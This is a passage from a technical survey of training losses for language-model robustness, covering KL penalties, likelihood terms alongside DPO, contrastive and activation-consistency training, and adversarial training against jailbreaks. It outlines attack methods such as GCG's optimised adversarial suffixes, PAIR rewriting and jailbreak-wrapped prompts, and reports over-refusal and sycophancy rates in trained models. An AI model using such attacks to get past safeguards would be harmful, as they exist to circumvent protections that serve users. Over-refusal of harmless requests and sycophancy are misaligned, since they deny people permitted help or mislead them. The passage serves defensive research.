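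A likelihood term can itself make a model's output less varied, as supervised fine-tuning did in Olmo 3. Li and colleagues propose a different loss. In its simplest form, it takes probability only from the most probable wrong token and stops once the target is the most probable token. On models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, it matched cross-entropy on the tasks it trained for, produced more varied output, and reduced forgetting of earlier abilities by 83%.

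### Forward and reverse KL

Reinforcement learning usually protects the original model's behaviour with a penalty on $\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})$, called reverse KL because the model being trained comes first. This penalty is averaged over text the current model generates, so it is large when the model writes things the original would not have written. The likelihood term corresponds to forward KL, which is averaged over the target texts and is therefore large when the model gives them little probability.

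Suppose the original model gives each of two good next tokens a probability of 0.5 and gives a nonsense token one in a billion.

| Changed model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Good tokens at 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| Good tokens at 0.495 each, nonsense at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Forward KL is better than reverse KL at preventing the loss of good options, but worse at preventing small amounts of nonsense, which matters for long text. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, 63% of 100-token responses contain at least one nonsense token, yet the cross-entropy rises by only 0.01 per token.

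*TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, states the general rule that the forward KL penalty goes to infinity as the model's probability for a supported outcome goes to zero, while an outcome the model has dropped adds nothing to reverse KL. It also applies Pinsker's inequality, by which a forward KL of $\delta$ keeps every outcome's probability within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of its target. For one token with a divergence of 0.02, the bound is 0.10. But divergence adds up over a response, so a hundred tokens at 0.02 each give a total of 2 and a bound of 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

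Forward and reverse KL also differ in whether they can restore a token whose probability has fallen to near zero. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the gradients and shows that the direct push on such a token's logit vanishes under reverse KL, where it is multiplied by the model's current probability for the token, but not under forward KL. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a related result for a full reinforcement learning run. If a penalty toward the original model is weak enough to let the model improve, it pulls the model back significantly only after the probability of the best responses has fallen exponentially.

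A forward KL penalty does not guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) solves for the best trade-off between a reward and a weighted forward KL. In the solution, every strategy the original model used keeps some probability, but possibly very little. If two strategies start at 0.5 each and their rewards differ by 50 times the KL weight, the lower-reward one ends just under 0.01, compared with about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ under reverse KL.

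Neither forward nor reverse KL does better in every experiment. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results in mathematics with reverse KL on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and suggests that forward KL kept the output too random. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared both with its own variant, CoKL. With forward or reverse KL, the model either got fewer answers right than with CoKL or strayed further from the original model's range of correct answers. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a KL penalty toward the original model limited what the model learned in mathematics, and still preserved less of that learning than replaying the model's successful answers did. One reason is that the original model cannot anchor abilities acquired during training.

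### Choosing prompts, averages and weights

Applying the likelihood term to prompts the robustness loss already uses takes the least computation. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO already computes the preferred response's log-probability, so their term adds no computation. However, it directly protects only those responses. A developer can also pair the target output with a perturbed prompt, for instance by training the model to give the usual answer despite a typo. The likelihood term is then itself a robustness loss, and the clean prompt must also be included in the data. Separate utility data cover behaviour missing from the robustness data, such as writing recipes or code.

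*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves a theorem that shows why that last option matters. It treats a model as a mixture that shows its old behaviour with probability $b$ and a new one otherwise. If the two behaviours do not overlap and all the training text shows the new one, the forward KL is $\log\frac{1}{1-b}$ plus a term that does not depend on $b$. This is lowest at $b = 0$, so minimising it removes the old behaviour even if the model began with a perfect copy of it. If 5% of the training text shows the old behaviour, the optimum is $b = 0.05$.

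A chatbot can learn to refuse one request and answer another, but the mixture has no prompts, so the 5% describes only cases where the model fails to tell such requests apart. Chen and colleagues simulated a similar mixture of two bell curves. Forward KL toward the new behaviour reduced the overlap with the old one by 0.12, while reverse KL left the old behaviour largely intact. Forward KL preserves variety only within the text it averages over.

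Averaging the loss within each response, rather than summing it over tokens, changes the optimum. A sum gives a 1,000-token response as much weight as a hundred 10-token responses. An average gives all responses equal weight, so each token of a long response counts for less. Suppose half the good answers to a prompt have 10 tokens and half have 100. The summed loss is lowest when the model gives each kind half the time. The averaged loss is lowest when the model gives the short kind 91% of the time, so the model no longer converges on the author's distribution.

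Averaging the likelihood term over tokens also reduces the effect of a given weight relative to the DPO term, which uses summed log-probabilities. In the opening example, the likelihood term added 0.92 to model B's loss. If it were averaged over a 100-token preferred response, it would add only 0.009. Liu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005 with summed log-probabilities and 0.2 in a later variant with averages. These coefficients would give each token the same weight in a 40-token response.

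A fixed weight can also become too strong or too weak as the two losses change in size during training. Some methods therefore adapt it, as *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* does by a rule based on the ratio of its losses. Another approach starts from a constraint. The developer decides how high the cross-entropy may go, say $c$, and minimises the robustness loss subject to that limit. The standard way to solve such a problem is to minimise

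$$L_{\text{robust}} + w\,(L_{\text{CE}} - c)$$

and to raise $w$ whenever the cross-entropy exceeds $c$ and lower it, though never below zero, when there is room to spare. At the solution, $w$ is the price of the constraint, meaning the rate at which the robustness loss would fall if the limit were relaxed. With $w$ at 0.2, allowing 0.1 more cross-entropy would reduce the robustness loss by about 0.02. A limit is easier to interpret than a weight, because a developer can measure the original model's cross-entropy and decide how much worse is acceptable. But for neural networks, whose losses are not convex, some of the best compromises may not be the minimum for any fixed weight.

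### The supervised loss as an adversarial regulariser

Liu and colleagues proved the best-known theorem about adding cross-entropy to a preference loss. It addresses overoptimisation, in which training can drive a model toward responses unlike those in the data, where a reward learned from a limited number of human comparisons is unreliable. They illustrate this with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which a person preferred $a$ to $b$. DPO's loss is lowest when $b$ has probability zero, however the remaining probability is divided between $a$ and $c$, so a model that gives $a$ and $c$ half the time each minimises the loss. Adding a likelihood term on $a$ moves all the probability to $a$.

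The general argument begins with a reward model $r$, which gives each response a score. Under the usual assumption about human choices, the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$. Write $L_D(r)$ for how badly $r$ predicts the $N$ comparisons in the data. Rather than trusting the one reward model with the best fit, Liu and colleagues look for the language model $p$ that does best under the least favourable plausible one:

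$$\max_p \min_r \left\{ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \beta\,\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})\right] + L_D(r) \right\}$$

Here $y$ comes from $p$, $y'$ comes from a baseline $p_{\text{base}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how pessimistic the choice of reward model is. The baseline is needed because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. The inner minimum selects a reward model that fits the data reasonably well but scores $p$ poorly against the baseline. If the data do not cover a response, the reward model can give it a low score without fitting the data any worse, so $p$ gains nothing by producing it.

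Nobody can easily run this search on a language model, so the proof simplifies it. Under a condition on the set of reward models, the order of maximum and minimum does not matter. With the minimum outside, the best language model for any given $r$ has a known form:

$$p_r(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best attainable value of the reward minus the KL penalty is then $\beta \log Z_r(x)$, which leaves

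$$\min_r \left\{ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_{\text{base}}}\left[-r(x,y') + \beta \log Z_r(x)\right] + L_D(r) \right\}$$

Solving the formula for $p_r$ for the reward gives $r = \beta \log (p_r / p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_r$. After substitution the two $\log Z_r$ terms cancel, a constant that depends only on the reference drops out, and $L_D$ turns into the DPO loss:

$$\min_p \left\{ \lambda\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_{\text{base}}}\left[-\log p(y' \mid x)\right] + L_{\text{DPO}}(p) \right\}$$

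The first part is ordinary cross-entropy on the baseline's responses. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses as the baseline, which gives the same likelihood term that others had added for practical reasons.

The guarantee compares the trained model $\hat p$ with any other model $p^*$ that the data cover. To measure coverage, take a reward model's average error when it compares responses from $p^*$ with baseline responses, and divide by its root-mean-square error on the data. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest such ratio over all reward models in the set, or zero if that is negative. If $C$ is small, no reward model can fit the data well and still badly misjudge $p^*$. The data need not cover every possible model, only the one in the comparison. With $J$ for the average true reward, the theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

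$$J(p^*) - J(\hat p) \le \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(p^* \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})\right]}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

$R$ is the largest possible reward, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the complexity of the set of reward models and with the confidence demanded. Quadrupling the number of comparisons, $N$, halves the bound. Less pessimism is needed as $N$ grows. The theorem sets both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the weight on cross-entropy, $\lambda\beta$, shrinks as $1/N$.

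The bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose there are 60,000 comparisons, roughly the size of one dataset in the experiments, $C$ and $\iota$ both have the optimistic value of 1, and the KL term is zero. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the gap is at most 0.07. If they range from 0 to 5, the bound is about 112, even though the gap cannot exceed 5.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about average reward. Broken sentences lower a model's reward only as much as the people comparing responses would mark them down, and the theorem does not separately limit repetition, lost knowledge or lost variety. It covers preference losses, so it does not apply to representation losses or away losses.

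Liu and colleagues extend the bound to a different mix of prompts by multiplying it by the largest factor by which any prompt is more common in the new mix than in training. If that factor is five, the bound is five times as large. If the new mix includes a kind of prompt that was absent from training, the bound is infinite. Novel jailbreaks are prompts of this kind, so the theorem gives no guarantee of robustness to them.

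The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum. It does not establish whether gradient descent on a neural network reaches that minimum, or how squeezing and displacement affect training.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, criticize the step that swaps maximum and minimum. The swap is valid if, for example, the set of reward models is convex, meaning that any blend of two models in the set is also in the set. The reward models that a neural network can represent do not generally form a convex set. Huang and colleagues construct an example with two candidate reward models. For one prompt, both models assign a reward of 0.5 to a common response. There are also two rare responses. One model assigns 1 to the first and 0 to the second, and the other model assigns the reverse.

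However many comparisons there are, in at least 6% of cases they include neither rare response. The two candidates then fit the comparisons equally well, and the cross-entropy on text from the reference model is the same for both, so minimizing the combined loss can select the wrong candidate and train the model toward the worthless response. With a small $\beta$, the resulting model scores at least 1/16 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one that always gives the common response. With a larger $\beta$, there is still a gap that shrinks only as $1/\log N$. No weight on the cross-entropy helps. The original maximin problem avoids this failure because its solution is one model that does tolerably under both candidates, whereas the swapped version selects a candidate first. Replacing DPO's logarithm with a function derived from the chi-squared divergence restores an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.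 This example was constructed as a worst case, so it refutes the general guarantee but doesn't show that the cross-entropy term usually fails.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that the guarantee requires a baseline that the data cover well, while preference datasets often contain responses from models quite unlike the one in training. This objection is strong when the original model writes the targets. It is much weaker when the targets are the preferred responses themselves, because a response's probability of being the preferred one in a pair is at most twice its probability under the data source. Barla and colleagues instead train several models on separate parts of the data and favour responses to which all of them assign a reasonable probability. Their proof requires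 no knowledge of the data source, but it covers only finite sets of prompts and responses. In experiments on models of up to 34 billion parameters, the method did better than DPO.

Some evidence suggests that pessimism about rewards can preserve response quality, a benefit usually credited to staying close to the original model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning with either an ordinary or a pessimistic reward model, and compared their responses with human-written ones. Without a KL penalty, the win rate under the ordinary reward fell from 40.2% to 7.2%. Under the pessimistic reward it rose from 36.0% to 40.8%, although the model's KL divergence from its starting point was about ten times as large.

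## Experiments with losses on internal representations

To test whether a likelihood term preserves generation quality under a representation loss, one would train a model on that loss with and without the term and compare the outputs. The experiments so far include only parts of that comparison.

### Contrastive Instruction Tuning

Contrastive Instruction Tuning (CoIN), which Yan and colleagues published in 2024, trains a chat model to treat differently worded versions of an instruction alike. Each training example has an instruction, an input and a desired output. The poster *Contrastive Instruction Tuning (CoIN)*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues, gives an example in which the instruction asks whether one sentence is accurate given another. The positive example rewords the instruction to ask whether one can conclude the sentence if the other is true, and keeps the same input and answer. The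 negative example keeps the original instruction but has different sentences and a different answer.

Yan and colleagues first took negative examples from other tasks. The loss converged quickly but robustness barely improved, because the model's activations for different tasks were already far apart. A negative example with the same instruction as the original is harder to distinguish from it.

Let $h$ be the activation at the last token of the original example, $h^+$ that of the paraphrased version and $h_j^-$ those of the negatives. The contrastive loss is

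$$L_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h, h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.05, which magnifies small differences in similarity. With a single negative, similarities of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to the negative give a loss of 0.127. If the similarity to the negative drops to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.0003.

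The negatives in the contrastive loss rule out the total collapse that a plain distance loss permits. If every activation were the same, the loss with one negative would be 0.69, not zero. But the loss compares activations only with one another, not with the unembeddings that turn them into words. Rotating all the final activations together would scramble the logits while leaving every cosine similarity unchanged. The model could also take a shortcut. Because the last token comes after the answer, and a negative always has a different answer, the model can push negatives away by attending only to the answer.

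CoIN adds a cross-entropy loss on the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, for every example in the batch. Since the batch includes the paraphrased instructions, this term also trains the model directly to answer correctly when the wording changes.

### CoIN against cross-entropy alone

Yan and colleagues started with Alpaca, an early open chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA on 52,000 instructions. They trained it on 52,002 examples from 25 public datasets, all with a fixed set of possible answers, and gave each example one paraphrased instruction. For comparison, they also trained Alpaca on the same data with cross-entropy alone.

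They tested both models on ten sets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging grammar or sentiment. Three of the ten are versions of one inference task. Training had covered these tasks but not the wording of the test instructions. Each set had six clean instructions and six for each kind of alteration: misspellings ("seVntence"), substituted words ("ascertain" for "identify"), a random string of ten characters at the end, or a complete rewording.

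| Test instructions | Cross-entropy only | CoIN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.2 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Misspelled characters | 65.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 |
| Substituted words | 63.1 | 67.5 | 4.4 |
| Random string added | 65.8 | 68.8 | 3.0 |
| Reworded | 67.9 | 69.4 | 1.5 |

CoIN had the higher average accuracy in every group, and it also improved accuracy on clean instructions. It gained least on reworded instructions, although paraphrases were the only alterations it was trained on. In plots of the activations, CoIN similarly moved the misspelled and word-substituted versions close to the clean ones, while the reworded ones stayed further away.

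The gains also varied by task, from 6.3 points for judging grammar and 5.4 for recognising paraphrases to only 1.7 for inference and 1.4 for sentiment, where the comparison model was already at 89%. Recognising paraphrases is close to what the contrastive loss trains, so part of that gain may come from practice at the task rather than from robustness to instructions.

Yan and colleagues report that CoIN also made performance more consistent, with the standard deviation under misspellings falling from 11.7 to 9.8. Most of that 9.8 reflects differences in difficulty between the test sets, since CoIN's ten average scores alone have a standard deviation of 9.1. The breakdown by task better shows how much the wording matters. The standard deviation fell from 11.0 to 5.9 for recognising paraphrases and from 9.2 to 3.9 for grammar, but only from 3.7 to 3.5 for inference.

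These results are good evidence that adding a contrastive loss to cross-entropy helps. Yan and colleagues trained every model with the cross-entropy term, so the results are not evidence that cross-entropy protects a model from the contrastive loss.

### How much weight the contrastive loss can bear

The nearest thing to such evidence is an experiment in which they varied the weight of the contrastive loss. Their paper prints the objective as

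$$L_{\text{CoIN}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \max\!\left(\lambda,\ \frac{L_{\text{CE}}}{L_{\text{ctr}}}\right) L_{\text{ctr}}$$

where training treats the ratio as a fixed number at each step. Multiplying the contrastive loss by the ratio scales it to the size of the cross-entropy. The paper calls $\lambda$ an upper bound on the contrastive loss's weight, but the maximum of two numbers can never be smaller than either, so in this formula $\lambda$ is a lower bound. It would be an upper bound if the formula had a minimum in place of the maximum.

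The table gives average accuracy on the ten sets for three kinds of altered instruction. The last column is for one set, MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| $\lambda$ | Misspellings | Substituted words | Random string | MRPC, misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 65.6 | 63.1 | 65.8 | 52.1 |
| 1 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 63.3 |
| 10 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
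| 100 | 68.6 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 73.5 |
| 1,000 | 69.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 72.4 |
| 10,000 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 69.1 | 64.3 |
| 100,000,000 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 67.5 | 46.2 |

The results at both ends of this table fit a minimum much better than a maximum. Suppose the cross-entropy is 0.5 and the contrastive loss has fallen to 0.0003, a ratio of about 1,500. At $\lambda = 1$, the maximum would give the contrastive loss a weight of 1,500, making it count as much as the cross-entropy. The minimum would give it a weight of 1, so it would count for almost nothing. In the experiment, the averages at $\lambda = 1$ are within half a point of those for cross-entropy alone.

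At the other end, with a limit of 100 million, the maximum would multiply the contrastive loss by at least that much and make the cross-entropy negligible. Yet the model trained with this limit scored 65.0 with misspelled instructions, compared with 46.3 for Alpaca before this training. It had evidently learned the tasks, which it does through the cross-entropy. Under the minimum, a limit of 100 million would hardly ever take effect, and the two losses would have equal size throughout.

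Equal size sounds harmless, but it has an odd consequence. The contrastive part of the update is then

$$\frac{L_{\text{CE}}}{L_{\text{ctr}}}\,\nabla L_{\text{ctr}} = L_{\text{CE}}\,\nabla \log L_{\text{ctr}}$$

so training lowers the logarithm of the contrastive loss, which can go on falling long after the loss itself has become negligible. The pressure on the activations persists, much as an away loss keeps pushing down a response that the model no longer gives. A limit of 1,000 makes the pressure fade once the contrastive loss is less than a thousandth of the cross-entropy. This may be why that setting did best.

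Too much weight harmed some tasks more than others. As $\lambda$ rose from 1,000 to 100 million, the average score with misspelled instructions fell by 4.4 points, and MRPC accounts for 2.6 of those points. Accuracy on RTE, where the model judges whether a passage implies a statement, rose from 78.5 to 80.3, the experiment's best RTE result with misspelled instructions. MRPC scores are also erratic. They differ by 11 points between cross-entropy alone and $\lambda = 1$, although the overall averages for those two settings are nearly identical.

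Yan and colleagues describe the decline at high weights as harm to the model's generation ability, but they measured only the accuracy of short, fixed answers. A score of 46.2 on a yes-or-no question is below chance, and it could mean that the model chose the wrong option or wrote something that was neither. Nobody tested whether the model could still write a paragraph. The likelihood term in CoIN would not have done much to protect that ability directly, since its target outputs were the same kind of short answer.

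### The source of the likelihood term

CoIN took its likelihood term, and the reason for having one, from *BRIO*. But the contrastive loss in *BRIO* works on the probabilities of whole summaries and not on activations. For a better candidate summary $S_i$ and a worse one $S_j$, it is

$$\max\left(0,\ f(S_j) - f(S_i) + m_{ij}\right)$$

where $f$ is a summary's log-probability, adjusted for length, and the margin $m_{ij}$ grows with the difference in rank. If all the candidates become less probable by the same factor and have the same length, the loss does not change. This is the weakness of a preference loss, and cross-entropy on the reference summary counters it directly. For a loss on activations the case has to rest on other grounds, such as the rotation described above.

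The summariser in *BRIO* needed very little cross-entropy to score well on ROUGE. Even when cross-entropy had a thousandth of the ranking loss's weight, the mixture scored higher than cross-entropy alone. But unreadable summaries can also score well on ROUGE.

A robustness or ranking loss can also correct flaws that cross-entropy would otherwise teach the model to copy from its targets. Some of the reference summaries, written for a news website, contain the phrase "click here", including 331 of the 11,490 in the test set. The ordinary summariser learned the phrase and produced it in 96 of its summaries. The model that Liu and colleagues trained with both losses never produced it, probably because candidates with the phrase tended to rank low.

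### Training on activations without cross-entropy

Irpan and colleagues trained models on a representation loss with no likelihood term at all. Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), uses pairs of prompts: a clean one, $x$, and a wrapped one, $\tilde{x}$, which adds a jailbreak or the user's opinion. The loss is

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\lVert h_{t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h^{\text{init}}_{t,l}(x) \rVert^2$$

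where $l$ runs over the layers, $t$ over the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share, and $h^{\text{init}}$ comes from the model as it was before training. When Irpan and colleagues applied the loss to all tokens, training diverged. Restricting it to the shared ending made training stable, but gave the method less to work with when a jailbreak adds text at the end of the prompt.

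The experiments compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an existing method that works on outputs. In BCT, the model answers the clean prompt before training, and training then minimises cross-entropy on that answer given the wrapped prompt. BCT's robustness loss is therefore a likelihood term on the original model's outputs.

Before trying ACT, Irpan and colleagues checked the best result it could achieve. While Gemma 2 2B read a wrapped prompt, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. Overwriting every layer raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%, and overwriting a single layer raised it to 65%. Training with ACT raised it to 64%, about two-fifths of the gain from overwriting every layer. Full overwriting fell short of 100% partly because the model makes factual errors, and perhaps also because it can attend to the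 user's opinion once it starts to answer.

ACT did not severely damage the models, even though it has no cross-entropy term to preserve generation quality. After sycophancy training, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose by 0.6 to 1.9 points in three of the five models and fell by 2.4 points in Gemma 2 2B and 2.5 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The published responses from Gemini after ACT are fluent.

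Among the experiments with representation losses, this is the best evidence that such a loss can work without a likelihood term, though MMLU does not measure writing and several features of the set-up made damage less likely. The targets were fixed activations from a working model, so a constant activation could not satisfy the loss. Irpan and colleagues updated only the attention parameters and chose the learning rate that best balanced robustness and usefulness on separate validation data. Restricting ACT to the later half of Gemma 2 2B's layers left MMLU 1.4 points higher but reduced sycophancy less.

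### Activation and token losses against jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the training prompts that the model refused in their clean form but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak, which left between 830 and 1,330 per model. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the model answered, each averaged over two tests.

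| Model | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 / 82.5 | 19.4 / 81.6 | 9.5 / 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 / 83.9 | 19.1 / 85.4 | 10.5 / 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 / 93.8 | 57.8 / 94.8 | 27.0 / 89.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 / 95.1 | 47.5 / 97.1 | 14.7 / 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 / 93.8 | 38.1 / 88.3 | 5.7 / 75.5 |

BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT, but it also increased over-refusal, slightly in the Gemma models and substantially in Gemini. This increase is expected when cross-entropy is applied only to refusals. ACT used the same prompts but never trained the model to write a refusal, and three of the Gemma models answered a slightly larger share of harmless prompts after ACT. Irpan and colleagues suspect that ACT teaches a model to recognise fewer harmful prompts, but with fewer false alarms.

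The size of the difference for Gemini is uncertain because the two tests of harmless prompts contain only 86 and 105 items. Most of the difference comes from harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, of which Gemini answered 95.2% after ACT and 73.1% after BCT. The gap on plainer prompts was 3.5 points. Some BCT runs with other settings gave weaker protection and less over-refusal, so part of ACT's advantage may only reflect that it changed the model less. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless prompts with good answers would fix the over-refusal, but they left such data out to compare the methods in isolation.

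The scoring covers only whether a model refused, not how good its answers were. A less formal comparison suggests that the responses also differ in variety. Asked to play a boastful expert and explain how to make a drug ingredient, the BCT version of Gemini gave a stock refusal, while the ACT version stayed in character, withheld the instructions and warned about the dangers. Irpan and colleagues think BCT may narrow the range of responses because it trains on particular tokens. Cross-entropy on a single target can cause the same narrowing elsewhere, but they did not measure it in this case.

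### Do the two losses do the same work?

In the sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues tested whether making activations alike also makes the target outputs probable, which would make a likelihood term redundant beside a representation loss. They tracked each loss while training on the other. BCT lowered the cross-entropy but increased the distance between the activations for clean and wrapped prompts. ACT brought those activations closer together but barely lowered the cross-entropy.

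Yet the two methods reduced sycophancy almost equally well. The model avoided sycophancy 62.1% of the time before training, 73.3% after ACT and 74.0% after BCT. A model can thus learn to give the same answer to two prompts even as its internal processing of them becomes less similar. It can also become less sycophantic without becoming much more likely to repeat its original answers word for word, perhaps because it picks the right option but phrases the answer differently.

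A developer who wants matching activations and a high probability of the desired text therefore needs both losses, since a low value of one doesn't imply a low value of the other. The measurements are also mild evidence that ACT didn't cause the kind of collapse that a plain distance loss permits, because such a collapse would have raised the cross-entropy sharply. They come from one 4-billion-parameter model and one kind of training, and they leave open whether adding cross-entropy repairs damage done by a representation loss.

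Training on both losses at once might have shown this, but the result was uninformative. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained with both ACT and BCT had an attack success rate of 6.6% and answered 75.7% of harmless prompts, nearly the same as with BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues kept the weights that had suited each method separately, 1 for BCT and 0.0001 for ACT, and they suspect that BCT's gradient dominated. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales its updates by the recent size of the gradient, so a loss's weight has little effect when that loss is used alone and matters mainly when losses are combined. A weight that works for ACT alone is therefore a poor guide to the right weight in a mixture. The target outputs in this mixture also could not have restored helpfulness, because they were still all refusals.

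### Noise in the activations

Another approach disturbs the activations during training and asks the model to give the same output anyway. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, add random noise to a few layers, chosen by how strongly noise disturbs them. The objective has three parts:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{CE}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{soft}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{cons}}$$

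$L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy on the target output, computed without noise. $L_{\text{soft}}$ is the KL divergence from a smoothed version of the model's noise-free token probabilities to its probabilities under noise, and $L_{\text{cons}}$ is the divergence between the probabilities from two runs with different noise. All three losses are computed on the model's output probabilities, although the noise is added inside the model.

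A model could bring $L_{\text{cons}}$ to zero by predicting the same token probabilities in every context, just as constant activations bring a distance loss to zero. In principle, the cross-entropy term rules out this solution. Khadangi and colleagues used the same three weights in every experiment and never removed the cross-entropy term, so they did not measure how much it contributes.

For comparison, they trained each model with cross-entropy alone on the same 832 simple prompts and responses. Of their six benchmarks, IFEval comes closest to measuring generation quality, since it checks whether written responses follow explicit instructions. Across four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, 13 of 16 noisy versions scored lower on IFEval than the same model trained with cross-entropy alone. The largest drop was in Gemma 3 1B, from 37.5 to 29.2. But for Mistral 7B, 17 of 20 noisy versions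 scored higher, with a best score of 14.4 against 11.5 for cross-entropy alone.

Results on the other benchmarks were no more consistent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU, every noisy version of the Qwen model scored higher than cross-entropy alone, while every noisy version of Gemma scored lower. Khadangi and colleagues emphasise the best noisy result for each model and task. But they compared 20 noisy versions of Mistral with a single run, so the best of the 20 would often score higher even if the noise had no effect.

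Their main claim is that noise reduces hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. They tested it on 208 prompts in 17 categories. In Mistral 7B, accuracy on the causes of diseases rose from 93.3% to 100%, but scores on animals and the subjects of paintings fell below the original model's. Each category had only about a dozen prompts, so one or two answers could account for changes of this size. Grok 3 both wrote the training data and judged the answers, so a noisy version could have scored higher partly because its answers resembled Grok 3's.

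## Experiments with adversarial training against harmful requests

Khadangi and colleagues perturbed their models with random noise, whereas adversarial training searches for the most damaging perturbation. Each training step first holds the model fixed and changes a harmful prompt to make a harmful response as likely as possible. It then keeps the changed prompt and updates the model using a toward loss for a refusal, an away loss for the harmful response, and a cross-entropy loss on ordinary conversations. The next search runs against the updated model, so the model keeps training on attacks that still work.

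Of the three losses, only the cross-entropy involves ordinary prompts, so it alone penalises a model that refuses everything.

### R2D2

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which combines adversarial training with a cross-entropy term on target outputs. The attack it trains against, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to the prompt and keeps swapping them until the model is likely to begin a harmful answer. Finding one string takes about 20 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is too slow to repeat at every training step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. At each step it takes eight of them, improves their strings with five rounds of GCG and updates the model. Every 50 steps it restarts the strings for a fifth of the pool.

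For a harmful prompt with attack $\delta$, a harmful response $y^-$ and a fixed refusal $r$, the two robustness losses are

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - p(y^- \mid x+\delta)\right), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(r \mid x+\delta)$$

Unlike the plain log-probability, this away loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient with respect to the log-probability of the harmful response is $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 when the response has a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it has a probability of 0.01.

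The third loss is cross-entropy on UltraChat, a large collection of conversations. Mazeika and colleagues include it to "preserve model utility". Later authors credit them with finding that the model refuses everything without this term, but the main text of *HarmBench* reports no training run that omits it.

R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded against the finished model 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model. The gains were smaller against attacks that differ from GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers out of 10, R2D2 scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that the training preserves general performance.

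The two models share a base model but had different chat training, so the half-point gap only roughly measures the damage from adversarial training. Zephyr 7B is a closer comparison because R2D2 reuses Zephyr's training code and data. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) tested both on MT-Bench in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, and Zephyr scored 7.28 while R2D2 scored 5.74.

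### Continuous adversarial training

Most of R2D2's computation goes into searching over tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues avoid this search by attacking the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each prompt token and limits its length to a fraction of the average embedding's. Embeddings vary continuously, so the attack can follow the gradient directly, and ten steps are enough. By the paper's counts, a CAT run needs about 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2. The altered vectors usually don't correspond to real words, which leaves open whether a model that withstands them also withstands text attacks.

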